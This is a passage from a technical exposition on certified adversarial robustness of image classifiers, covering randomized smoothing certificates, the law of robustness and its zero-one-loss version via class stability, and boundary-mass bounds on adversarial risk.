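Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) first proved the larger radius, by a different method, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They also showed that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius than $R$, because for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares changes its smoothed label. The worst case is a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation.

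### What the smoothed certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original $f$. Suppose $f$ labels every number positive except those between 0.01 and 0.02. At $x=0$, a perturbation of 0.01 changes the label of $f$. With $\sigma=0.5$, however, only about 0.8% of the noisy inputs fall in the negative interval, so the certified radius for $g$ is about 1.2. The original $f$ is still vulnerable, so the guarantee holds only when $g$ makes the predictions.

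The smoothed classifier can be less accurate than the original. More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues also add noise during training, because noisy images are unlike anything in a clean training set. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy drops sharply without this step. Salman and colleagues trained on inputs chosen to fool the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy substantially.

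Salman and colleagues needed a gradient for their attack. Smoothing supplies one even when the labels are discrete, through the formula for the slope of the vote share. They tried an attack based on this formula, using the network's class probabilities instead of its labels. It was weak, and they suspect that its gradient estimates were too noisy. Their stronger attack also used the gradients of the network itself.

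Using more noise for inputs that can tolerate it can invalidate the proof. If $\sigma$ differs between $x$ and $x'$, the vote shares at the two inputs come from different noise distributions, and the proof doesn't relate them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region, but the method must certify separately that $\sigma$ is constant there.

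### A Lipschitz bound for random predictions

A classifier can add noise once and output the resulting label instead of taking a majority vote. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) studies such classifiers. The zero-one loss of such a classifier at an input is the probability that it outputs a wrong label, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

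Moving the input by $\varepsilon$ moves the centre of the noise by $\varepsilon$. The probability of any event then changes by at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$, and this includes the event that $f$ gives a wrong label. Hence, for every base classifier and every data distribution,

$$R_\varepsilon\;\le\;R_0+2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\;\le\;R_0+0.4\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

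This bound has the form $R_0+\varepsilon L$ with $L\approx0.4/\sigma$, a form that was impossible for ordinary classifiers. With $\sigma=0.5$, an attack of radius 0.25 raises the risk by at most 0.20. Rescaling the scores cannot affect the bound, because $\sigma$ is a distance in the input space.

Both risks in the formula are for the randomised classifier, so $R_0$ is the error rate of $f$ on noisy inputs. $R_0$ may be high if $\sigma$ is large enough to make the second term negligible. If $f$ predicts the sign of $x$, for example, then with $\sigma=0.5$ and an input at 0.1, the random prediction is wrong 42% of the time, whereas the majority vote is always right. But the majority vote's label again changes abruptly as the input varies, so its guarantee depends on the vote shares at each input.

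### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from $n$ noisy copies of the input. They use a lower confidence bound for $p_A$, and one minus that bound as the upper bound for $p_B$. They allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. If the votes are too close, the procedure abstains.

Even if all $n$ votes agree, $p_A$ might be slightly below 1. The lower bound is then $0.001^{1/n}$, which limits the certified radius:

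| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.5\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.5\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.2\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.8\sigma$ |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius than the one before. With 100,000 samples on 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for a larger ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 samples. But an attacker can exploit the classifier's option to abstain by moving the input to a point where the top two classes have almost equal vote shares.

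Later work has tried to get stronger certificates from fewer samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 samples and tightens the confidence bounds for problems with many classes. Still, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples as typical. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one evaluation, and its certificate is not subject to sampling error.

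### The maximum norm in high dimensions

Normal noise suits the Euclidean norm, but its certificates can be converted to $\ell_\infty$. Changing each of $d$ coordinates by at most $t$ gives a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $t\sqrt d$, so dividing the certified Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$ gives a valid $\ell_\infty$ radius. For a 32×32 colour image, $d=3{,}072$, and a Euclidean radius of 0.64 becomes 0.0116, or about 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For a 224×224 colour image, the same radius becomes less than half a step.

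Other kinds of noise hardly help. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent and identically distributed across the coordinates, and a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise changes this sum by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but an attacker who shifts every coordinate by $t$ changes it by $td$, so $\sigma$ must grow like $t\sqrt d$ for the noise to match the attack.

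In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extend the limit to any noise distribution. To guarantee a fixed $\ell_\infty$ radius for every base classifier, the noise must have variance that grows in proportion to $d$ in at least 99% of the pixels. Smoothing therefore can't do much better than dividing the Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$. They conclude that in high dimensions the noise will drown out the image.

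That conclusion is less certain than the theorem because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Going from 56×56 to 224×224 pixels multiplies $d$ by 16, but averaging each 4×4 block of pixels cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. If neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, $\sigma$ can therefore grow like $\sqrt d$, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius need not shrink as the resolution rises. This argument doesn't apply if the extra dimensions carry new information.

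The theorem also covers only certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the observed vote shares. A method that uses more knowledge of the classifier can do better. For example, the certified radius of $\ell_\infty$-distance networks is half the score margin in any number of dimensions.

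## Measuring the average distance to the decision boundary

The distance to the decision boundary depends only on a classifier's labels, unlike a certified radius, which depends on the scores that represent the classifier. A classifier's class stability is the average of this distance over the data. It can replace the Lipschitz constant in a theorem about how large a model must be to fit noisy data smoothly.

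### Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the original, squared-error version of the law that Das and colleagues extended to Bregman divergences. It concerns models with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. The labels lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level $\sigma^2>0$ is the average variance of the label given the input. With high probability, every model whose mean squared training error is at least $\xi$ below $\sigma^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least

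$$L\;\ge\;a\,\frac{\xi}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $a$ depends only on the data distribution. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it constant as $d$ grows takes about $nd$ parameters.

The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. A distribution is $c$-isoperimetric if, for every bounded function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t\ge0$,

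$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-\mathbb E\,g|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

A normal distribution with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate has $c=1$, and inputs drawn from it have length about 1. The uniform distribution on the unit sphere also qualifies, with a $c$ that doesn't grow with $d$. For $c=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, a 1-Lipschitz function differs from its mean by more than 0.054 on at most 2.2% of inputs.

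The core of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random signs and the model must fit them exactly:

1. Fix one function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. Its mean is at least 1 away from either $+1$ or $-1$, so by isoperimetry $g$ takes that value with probability at most $2\exp(-d/2cL^2)$.
2. That label occurs on roughly half of the examples, and $g$ must hit the improbable value on all of them. The probability of this is about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, leaving out constants in the exponent.
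3. With $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.
4. A grid over $p$ bounded parameters has $\log N$ of order $p$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof uses Lipschitz functions in step 1, where the output must change slowly with the input, and in step 4, where it must change slowly with the parameters. A classifier's label doesn't change slowly with either. With $L=\infty$ the isoperimetric bound is 2, which is trivial because a probability is at most 1.

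For constant $L$, the law is essentially the best possible. With high probability, random points on the unit sphere are at least 1 apart, so smooth bumps around the training inputs can fit any labels. Storing the centres and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke work with squared error because regression is "much better suited to working with Lipschitz constants". Their theory extends to other Lipschitz losses, but the zero-one loss isn't Lipschitz. They leave open which other notions of smoothness trade off against model size, though not all do. They report that for two-layer networks, a measure called the Barron norm can be optimal at the same time as the network's size.

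### Class stability

Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, introduced class stability to compare classifiers whose Lipschitz constants are all infinite. They integrate the distance to the decision boundary over the input domain, giving every region of equal volume the same weight. Their examples, with inputs from −1 to 1, show what the measure rewards:

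| Classifier | Integral of the distance | Average for uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Step at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step at −½ | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Step at 0, with the labels of −½ and ½ flipped | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Step at 0, with the label of every irrational number flipped | 0 | 0 |

Liu and Hansen print 0.5 for the third integral, but the distances add up to 0.375. Moving the step towards the edge raises the stability, because fewer inputs are then close to the step. A constant classifier has no boundary, so its stability is infinite. High stability is therefore useful only when the classifier is also accurate.

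Flipping two single points cuts the stability by more than half, even though a random input almost never hits them. Liu and Hansen also define a version that ignores sets of zero volume, under which the step at 0 and its two altered forms all score 1. They prove that for any measurable classifier on a closed and bounded domain, some neural network is almost as stable in this sense and disagrees with the classifier only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The theorem does not limit the network's width, so it does not establish how many parameters the network needs to be this stable.

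*The Price of Robustness*, by von Berg, Fono and colleagues, addresses that cost. It replaces the integral by an average over the data distribution,

$$S(f)=\mathbb E\big[\inf\{\|x-z\|_2 : f(z)\ne f(x)\}\big],$$

and puts $S(f)$ where Bubeck and Sellke had the Lipschitz constant. A large $S$ corresponds to a small $L$.

### A law for the zero-one loss

The theorem relies on a standard measure of how well a family $\mathcal F$ of classifiers can fit noise. Let the labels be $\pm1$, draw $n$ inputs, and flip a fair coin $s_i=\pm1$ for each. The Rademacher complexity is

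$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\Big|\Big].$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)$ is 1 if the family contains a matching classifier for every sequence of coin flips, and about $0.8/\sqrt n$ for a single classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ordinary risk of every classifier in the family exceeds its training error by at most $\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$.

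Suppose that the inputs are $c$-isoperimetric, that the family is finite with $\log|\mathcal F|\ge n$, and that every member has class stability above $S$. Under mild conditions on the domain and on the labels at the boundary, von Berg and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)\;\le\;A\max\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\;\;\frac{\sqrt c}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\;\;2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\Big)\Big\},$$

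where $A$ is a universal constant. A family can therefore be very large and still be unable to fit noise, provided that all of its members are stable.

The law follows by turning this around. Let $R^*$ be the lowest ordinary risk in the family, and assume $R^*\ge\xi>0$. Take only the classifiers whose stability is so high that the bound on their complexity is at most $\xi/3$. If $n$ is large enough, their training error is less than $\xi$ below their risk, so it stays above $R^*-\xi$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier with a training error of at most $R^*-\xi$ has

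$$S(f)\;<\;\max\Big\{\frac{3A}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\;\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6A}{\xi}}\Big\}.$$

With $\log|\mathcal F|$ of order $p$, this limit grows like $\sqrt{p/nd}$. CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$ values per image, so $nd$ is about 154 million:

| Parameters $p$ | $p/n$ | $\sqrt{p/nd}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 0.057 |
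| 5 million | 100 | 0.18 |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |

At $p=n$ the factor is $1/\sqrt d$, and at $p=nd$ it no longer depends on the dimension. The last column shows only the scaling and omits the multiplier $3A\sqrt c/\xi$, which is also part of the limit. If $A$ and $c$ were both 1, an overfit of $\xi=0.1$ would multiply every entry by 30, and the limit would reach 1, the typical length of an input, at about 170,000 parameters.

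### How stable a classifier can be

Isoperimetry also limits class stability directly, regardless of the number of parameters. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance $1/d$ per coordinate and the classifier assigns its two labels equally often. The average distance to the decision boundary is then largest when the boundary is a hyperplane through the centre. This maximum is about $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.014 for $d=3{,}072$.

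Something similar holds for any $c$-isoperimetric distribution. On a convex domain the signed distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so it stays close to its mean. If it is positive for one label and negative for the other, and both labels are common, the mean must be close to zero. When the rarer label has probability $q$, this reasoning gives

$$S(f)\;\le\;\Big(2.5+\sqrt{2\log(2/q)}\Big)\sqrt{c/d}.$$

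For $q=\tfrac12$, the right-hand side is about $4.2\sqrt{c/d}$. A single classifier already has a complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt n$, so $A$ must be at least 0.8. With $\log|\mathcal F|\ge n$ and $\xi\le\tfrac12$, the law's limit is therefore at least $4.8\sqrt{c/d}$. This is higher than $4.2\sqrt{c/d}$, so the law adds nothing to what isoperimetry already implies for classifiers that use both labels equally often.

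With $c=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, a class stability of 1 would require the rarer label to have a probability below $10^{-600}$. Such a classifier can still fit its training data. For example, if the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and the labels are random, a classifier can predict $+1$ everywhere except within 0.5 of each training input labelled $-1$. A new input is typically about 1.35 from the nearest training input, so the class stability is at least about 0.85. The training error is zero, but the classifier is wrong on half of all new inputs. Storing the training inputs labelled $-1$ takes about $nd/2$ numbers. The law applies fully to this kind of classifier and rules out memorising noise this stably with far fewer parameters.

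Real classes may form separate clusters, each isoperimetric on its own. Both labels can then be common while most inputs are far from the boundary, so a law for such mixtures would be more relevant to useful classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues remark that their theorem extends readily to mixtures too. But the proof of that extension would need a large average distance within each cluster, because one cluster can lie on the boundary even when the overall average is high.

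### The proof

The simplest approach uses the fact that a classifier is smooth away from its boundary. If $x$ is at least $r$ from the boundary, any input with the other label is at least $r$ away from $x$. The labels differ by 2, so the change in label divided by the change in input is at most $2/r$. Therefore, $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $4/S$ on the inputs farther than $S/2$ from the boundary.

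A classical theorem extends this restriction of $f$ to a function $F$ on the whole space with the same constant. Bubeck and Sellke's argument then limits how well the functions $F$ can fit coin flips.

$f$ and $F$ may differ only in the strip of inputs within $S/2$ of the boundary. The distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function with mean $S(f)\ge S$. By isoperimetry, the probability that this distance is half its mean or less is at most $2\exp(-dS^2/8c)$, so the strip contains little of the data.

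A small average probability isn't enough, because one classifier out of an enormous family may happen to have many training inputs in its strip. The proof considers every classifier and every subset of the sample that could lie there, which makes $|\mathcal F|\,2^n$ cases. This gives a term of order

$$\frac{\sqrt c}{S}\cdot\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{n\sqrt d},$$

which is larger than the corresponding term in the final theorem by a factor of $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal F|/n}$. For $\log|\mathcal F|=100n$, the factor is 10.

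A sharper route avoids this loss by writing the classifier as the sign of the signed distance, $f=\operatorname{sgn}(d_f)$. Replace the sign function by a ramp that rises from −1 to 1 as $d_f$ goes from $-S/2$ to $S/2$. The ramp has slope $2/S$, so Bubeck and Sellke's argument applies to it. The error from the replacement is

$$|f-\text{ramp}(d_f)|=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|d_f|}{S/2}\Big).$$

This error is continuous at the boundary, even though $f$ jumps there. It rises steadily to 1 on one side and falls steadily on the other, so it is also Lipschitz with constant $2/S$. By isoperimetry, its average over the sample is close to its expected value for all classifiers at once, with the same bound as for the ramp. The expected value is at most the probability of the strip. This gives the three terms of the theorem.

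The straight-line proof that $d_f$ is 1-Lipschitz requires a convex domain, although the theorem assumes only a connected one. On non-convex domains, such as a sphere, the Lipschitz constant is still at most 2. This changes the constants in the law but not its scaling.

### Infinite families and normalised co-stability

The proof counts classifiers, so it needs a finite family. As the earlier example $w\tanh(x)$ shows, high class stability isn't enough to make a grid of parameters work, so von Berg and colleagues use a quantity that also keeps the scores away from zero. For a classifier $f=\operatorname{sgn}(g)$ whose score $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L(g)$, the normalised co-stability is

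$$\bar S^*(g)=\frac{\mathbb E\,|g(x)|}{L(g)}.$$

This is the average certified radius for two classes. Since no certified radius exceeds the true distance to the boundary,

$$S(f)\;\ge\;\bar S^*(g),$$

with equality when $g$ is the signed distance function.

The theorem for infinite families assumes scores between −1 and 1 that are Lipschitz in the parameters, with constant $J$, and a parameter set of diameter $W$. For a grid with precision $\tau$, the main term in the limit becomes

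$$\frac{3A}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\,\sqrt{c\log\big(1+60\,WJ/\tau\big)}.$$

A fine grid adds only a small extra factor, about 5 when $WJ/\tau$ is a billion. The grid can't be arbitrarily coarse, however, because the complexity bound has another term proportional to $J\tau/\mathbb E|g|$. The published law omits this restriction on $\tau$, which cannot be right because the main term vanishes as $\tau$ grows.

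This law limits $\bar S^*$, the smaller of the two quantities. A small model that fits noise must have poor certificates on average, but its true distances could still be large. For the networks people run in practice, the finite law gives a stronger conclusion because it limits class stability itself. A network with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a family of at most $2^{32p}$ classifiers, so $\log|\mathcal F|\le22.2\,p$. Using this count weakens the bound by a factor of about 4.7, much the same as the grid does. The finite law also covers networks with discontinuous activations.

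Bubeck and Sellke's law needs some limit on the parameters, since they construct a three-layer network with enormous weights that violates it. But Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights. Shmalo puts the grid on functions instead of parameters, using the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change slope by more than $2L$ at a kink, whatever weights produce it.

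### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the score margin replaces $|g(x)|$. The proof splits the problem into $K$ two-class problems, each separating one class from the rest, and adds up their complexities. This multiplies the complexity bound by $K$.

The factor of $K$ also makes the limit on stability $K$ times as high. Because this limit grows only with the square root of $p$, the number of parameters that the law requires for a given stability falls by a factor of $K^2$. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the reference point falls from 154 million parameters to 1.5 million. Nothing suggests that classifiers with more classes need fewer parameters; the weaker requirement comes from treating the $K$ problems separately.

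### Experiments with wider networks

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These networks had four or eight hidden layers, with widths from 128 to 2,048 units. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 1,024. They compared only networks that reached 99% training accuracy, which excluded the narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10.

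On CIFAR-10, class stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off. Normalised co-stability followed the same pattern for the fully connected networks, but ordinary weight norms did not track accuracy as closely. The researchers explain that stability levelled off because the most accurate possible classifier has finite stability, so raising it further would reduce accuracy. But the fully connected networks reached only around 50% test accuracy, far below the best possible, so this explanation must refer to the best classifier that such networks can represent.

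On MNIST, the eight-layer networks at first became less stable as they got wider. Narrow networks needed up to seven epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Training continues to increase the margins after the predicted labels are correct, so the extra epochs gave the narrow networks an advantage. When all widths were trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout.

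Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks with Heaviside activations, which output only 0 or 1. These networks' scores are discontinuous, so the result suggests that the Lipschitz condition in the infinite-family theorem is needed only for the proof.

The measured distances have errors in both directions. The researchers attacked each test image with several methods and recorded the smallest successful perturbation, which can only overstate the true distance. If every attack failed, they recorded the largest radius tried, 2.0, which understates the distance the attacks would have found. They call the results conservative lower bounds, but only the second error makes the results too low. More than 90% of attacks succeeded, and the failures were mostly on the largest networks, so capping the distance at 2.0 may contribute to the levelling off. The overstatement could be worse for Heaviside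 networks, because attacks such as DeepFool follow gradients, and these networks' gradients are zero almost everywhere.

The experiments are compatible with the law but don't test it closely, because the law gives only an upper limit with an unknown constant. A count of the weights gives the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks about 1.2 million parameters at width 256 and 36 million at width 2,048, so $\sqrt{p/nd}$ grows about fivefold over that range. A network could stay far below the limit at every width, and stability could rise for other reasons.

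Von Berg and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on a linear task with normally distributed inputs in 784 dimensions, where $c$ is proportional to the variance, and varied that variance. For the two smallest variances, stability again rose with width and levelled off, but for larger variances the widest networks became less stable. This fits the view that isoperimetry matters, but the researchers say that confirming it would require testing more widths and more complex data.

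### How far the assumptions reach

The law needs a positive minimal risk $R^*$. Without it, the family might contain a stable classifier that makes no errors, and we could infer nothing about size from a good fit to the data. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively put the noise in MNIST at a couple of percent. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, the law for the zero-one loss requires $\xi$ to exceed 2.2%, so MNIST satisfies the assumption barely, if at all. $R^*$ is the risk of the best classifier in the family, not the one that training finds, so it can shrink as the network grows and the family gains better classifiers. The law also does not apply to a model that stops training once it reaches the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out for their own law.

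We do not know whether images satisfy isoperimetry. They probably occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so the relevant $d$ may be the dimension of that region. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They add that a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, and call their comparison with real data highly speculative. An effective dimension of 40 for CIFAR-10 would reduce $nd$ from 154 million to 2 million.

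Bubeck and Sellke's original law gives weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, requires the probability of a deviation $t$ to fall only like $e^{-t}$ instead of $e^{-t^2}$, which allows inputs with independent Laplace-distributed coordinates. The law still holds unchanged as long as $p$, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about $61n$. For much larger models, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant falls like $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter shows that for some distributions the law really does weaken in this way. Keeping the constant bounded then takes only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or 2.8 million with the full dimensions of CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that about $n$ may be enough on general distributions. A lower bound that holds for every bounded distribution grows like $n^{1/d}$, which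 is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

Even where the law holds, having $nd$ parameters makes stability possible but doesn't guarantee it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which only the last layer of the network is trained. In their setting, these models remain non-robust at every size, while another type of model becomes robust at about $nd$ parameters. Class stability is also an average, so it can be high even when a minority of inputs are very close to the boundary.

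Smoothness also does not undo the damage from fitting noise. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this for squared error under attack. If a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ has training loss $\hat R$, its training loss under an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$, while its expected loss on new data is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$. Suppose the labels are random signs, so $\sigma^2=1$, and a model with $L=0.5$ fits them perfectly. At an attack radius of 0.2, its training loss under attack is at most 0.01, but its expected loss on new data is at least 1.

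## Measuring the probability mass near the decision boundary

An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can change the predicted label only at inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Class stability averages the distance over all inputs, including those far out of the attacker's reach. The boundary mass instead counts the inputs within reach:

$$B_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x')\ne f(x)\big].$$

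Adding it to the ordinary risk bounds the adversarial risk, $R_\varepsilon(f)\le R_0(f)+B_\varepsilon(f)$, with no assumption about scores, gradients or the data.

### Boundary error and boundary mass

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) bases TRADES on the exact split of adversarial risk into ordinary risk and what it calls the boundary error. The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but gives a different label somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of it.

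Their example shows how much ordinary risk and boundary error can differ. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that predicts every label correctly has ordinary risk 0, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the opposite label, so its boundary error and adversarial risk are both 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has ordinary risk ½, boundary error 0, and adversarial risk ½.

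To get something trainable, Zhang, Xing and colleagues bound both terms by a surrogate loss $\varphi$ with $\varphi(0)\ge1$. Write $R_0^*$ for the Bayes risk, the lowest ordinary risk any classifier can have, and $R_\varphi^*$ for the lowest expected surrogate loss without an attack. For two classes and a single score $s$, their bound is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R_0^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb E\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(s(x')\,s(x)/\lambda\big).$$

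Here $R_\varphi(f)$ is the surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, $\psi$ is a function that depends on the surrogate (for the hinge loss $\psi(t)=t$), and $\lambda$ is any positive number. If the attacker can change the sign of the score, the product $s(x')s(x)$ is at most zero and $\varphi$ is at least 1. The last term compares $s(x')$ with $s(x)$ without using the true label, so it bounds the whole boundary mass and not just the boundary error. A small $\lambda$ penalises label changes heavily. In the striped example, the resulting training objective favours the constant classifier as $\lambda\to0$ and the striped one as $\lambda\to\infty$.

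TRADES kept about 57% accuracy under attacks by an adversary who knows the network, while the defences in an earlier survey kept at most about 47%. But the example with $s_n$ showed that minimising the TRADES objective does not necessarily minimise adversarial risk.

### A two-sided inequality

Replacing the boundary error by the boundary mass has a practical attraction. The boundary mass of a given classifier depends only on where the inputs lie, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data. Zhang, Peng and Yang, who call it the boundary susceptibility probability, prove that for two classes the replacement costs at most a factor of 2:

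$$\tfrac12\big[R_0(f)-R_0^*+B_\varepsilon(f)\big]\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(f)-R_0^*\;\le\;R_0(f)-R_0^*+B_\varepsilon(f).$$

The middle term compares the risk under attack with the best risk achievable *without* an attack. It is therefore larger than Frank's excess adversarial risk, which uses the best risk achievable under attack.

The proof treats each input separately. Let $\eta$ be the probability of the positive label at a given input, and let $\Delta=|\eta-\tfrac12|$. The lowest possible error at that input is then $\tfrac12-\Delta$.

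1. Suppose the classifier gives the same label throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The attacker can do nothing, and the excess is the same with or without an attack: 0 if the classifier picks the likelier label and $2\Delta$ if it doesn't.
2. Suppose the classifier gives both labels somewhere in the ball. The attacker then succeeds whatever the true label is, so the error is 1 and the excess is $1-(\tfrac12-\Delta)=\tfrac12+\Delta$. This input contributes 1 to the boundary mass and at most $2\Delta$ to the ordinary excess. The excess under attack is at least half of $1+2\Delta$ and at most 1.

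Averaging over the inputs gives the theorem, which holds for every data distribution.

Both constants are the best possible. The striped classifier has no ordinary excess, a boundary mass of 1 and an excess of 1 under attack, which matches the upper bound. In the earlier example where both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, the functions $s_n$ have a boundary mass of 1 and an adversarial risk of 1. The Bayes risk is ½, so the excess is only ½, which matches the lower bound.

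### The boundary mass as a perimeter

Around a smooth decision boundary, the inputs within $\varepsilon$ form a strip of width $2\varepsilon$. If the inputs have a continuous density $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ is small, then

$$B_\varepsilon(f)\;\approx\;2\varepsilon\int_{\text{boundary}}\rho\,dS.$$

The integral is the density-weighted perimeter of the decision regions. In two dimensions, this is the length of the boundary, with each piece weighted by how common inputs are there. In higher dimensions, area replaces length.

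For inputs with a standard normal distribution and a classifier that predicts the sign of the first coordinate, the weighted perimeter is the normal density at zero, about 0.4, in any number of dimensions. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the boundary mass is 0.8%. A classifier that predicts the sign of the product of 100 coordinates has 100 such boundaries, and its mass at the same radius is 55%. Multiplying its weighted perimeter by $2\varepsilon$ gives 80%, because this counts the overlaps between the strips around the boundaries more than once.

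The formula can also underestimate the boundary mass when a differently labelled region is small. Suppose inputs are uniform over a square of side 1, and the classifier assigns a different label only inside a disc of radius 0.001 near the middle. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula gives a boundary mass of 0.13%, but every input within 0.101 of the disc's centre is vulnerable, which is 3.2% of inputs. If the disc shrinks to a single point, its perimeter is zero, but about 3.1% of inputs are still within $\varepsilon$ of it. The perimeter is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the features of the boundary.

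Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, avoid this problem by requiring a bound at every radius. A classifier has boundary profile $K$ if $B_r(f)\le Kr$ for all $r>0$. It follows at once that

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;R_0(f)+K\varepsilon.$$

This bound has the same form as the Lipschitz bound that failed for the zero-one loss, with $K$ in place of $L$. Unlike $L$, $K$ depends on both the labels and the data. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves $K$ unchanged, but moving the data towards the boundary raises it. For a classifier that outputs the sign of one normal coordinate, $K$ is about 0.8.

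### Total variation

The perimeter also measures smoothness, though more weakly than the Lipschitz constant does. The density-weighted total variation of a smooth function $u$ is the average length of its gradient, $\mathbb E\|\nabla u(x)\|$. If a function takes only the values 0 and 1, its total variation is the weighted perimeter of the region where it equals 1.

The coarea formula connects the two cases by expressing the total variation of $u$ as the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the perimeter of the region where $u\ge t$. For the sigmoid $\sigma(kx)$ with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the region for each threshold is everything to the right of some point. Its weighted perimeter is the density at that point, ½, if the point lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Integrating over the thresholds gives $\tfrac12[\sigma(k)-\sigma(-k)]$, the average slope computed earlier. As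 $k$ grows, this tends to ½, which is the perimeter of the step, even though the Lipschitz constant diverges. The total variation of the step can therefore replace the average gradient in the first-order estimate.

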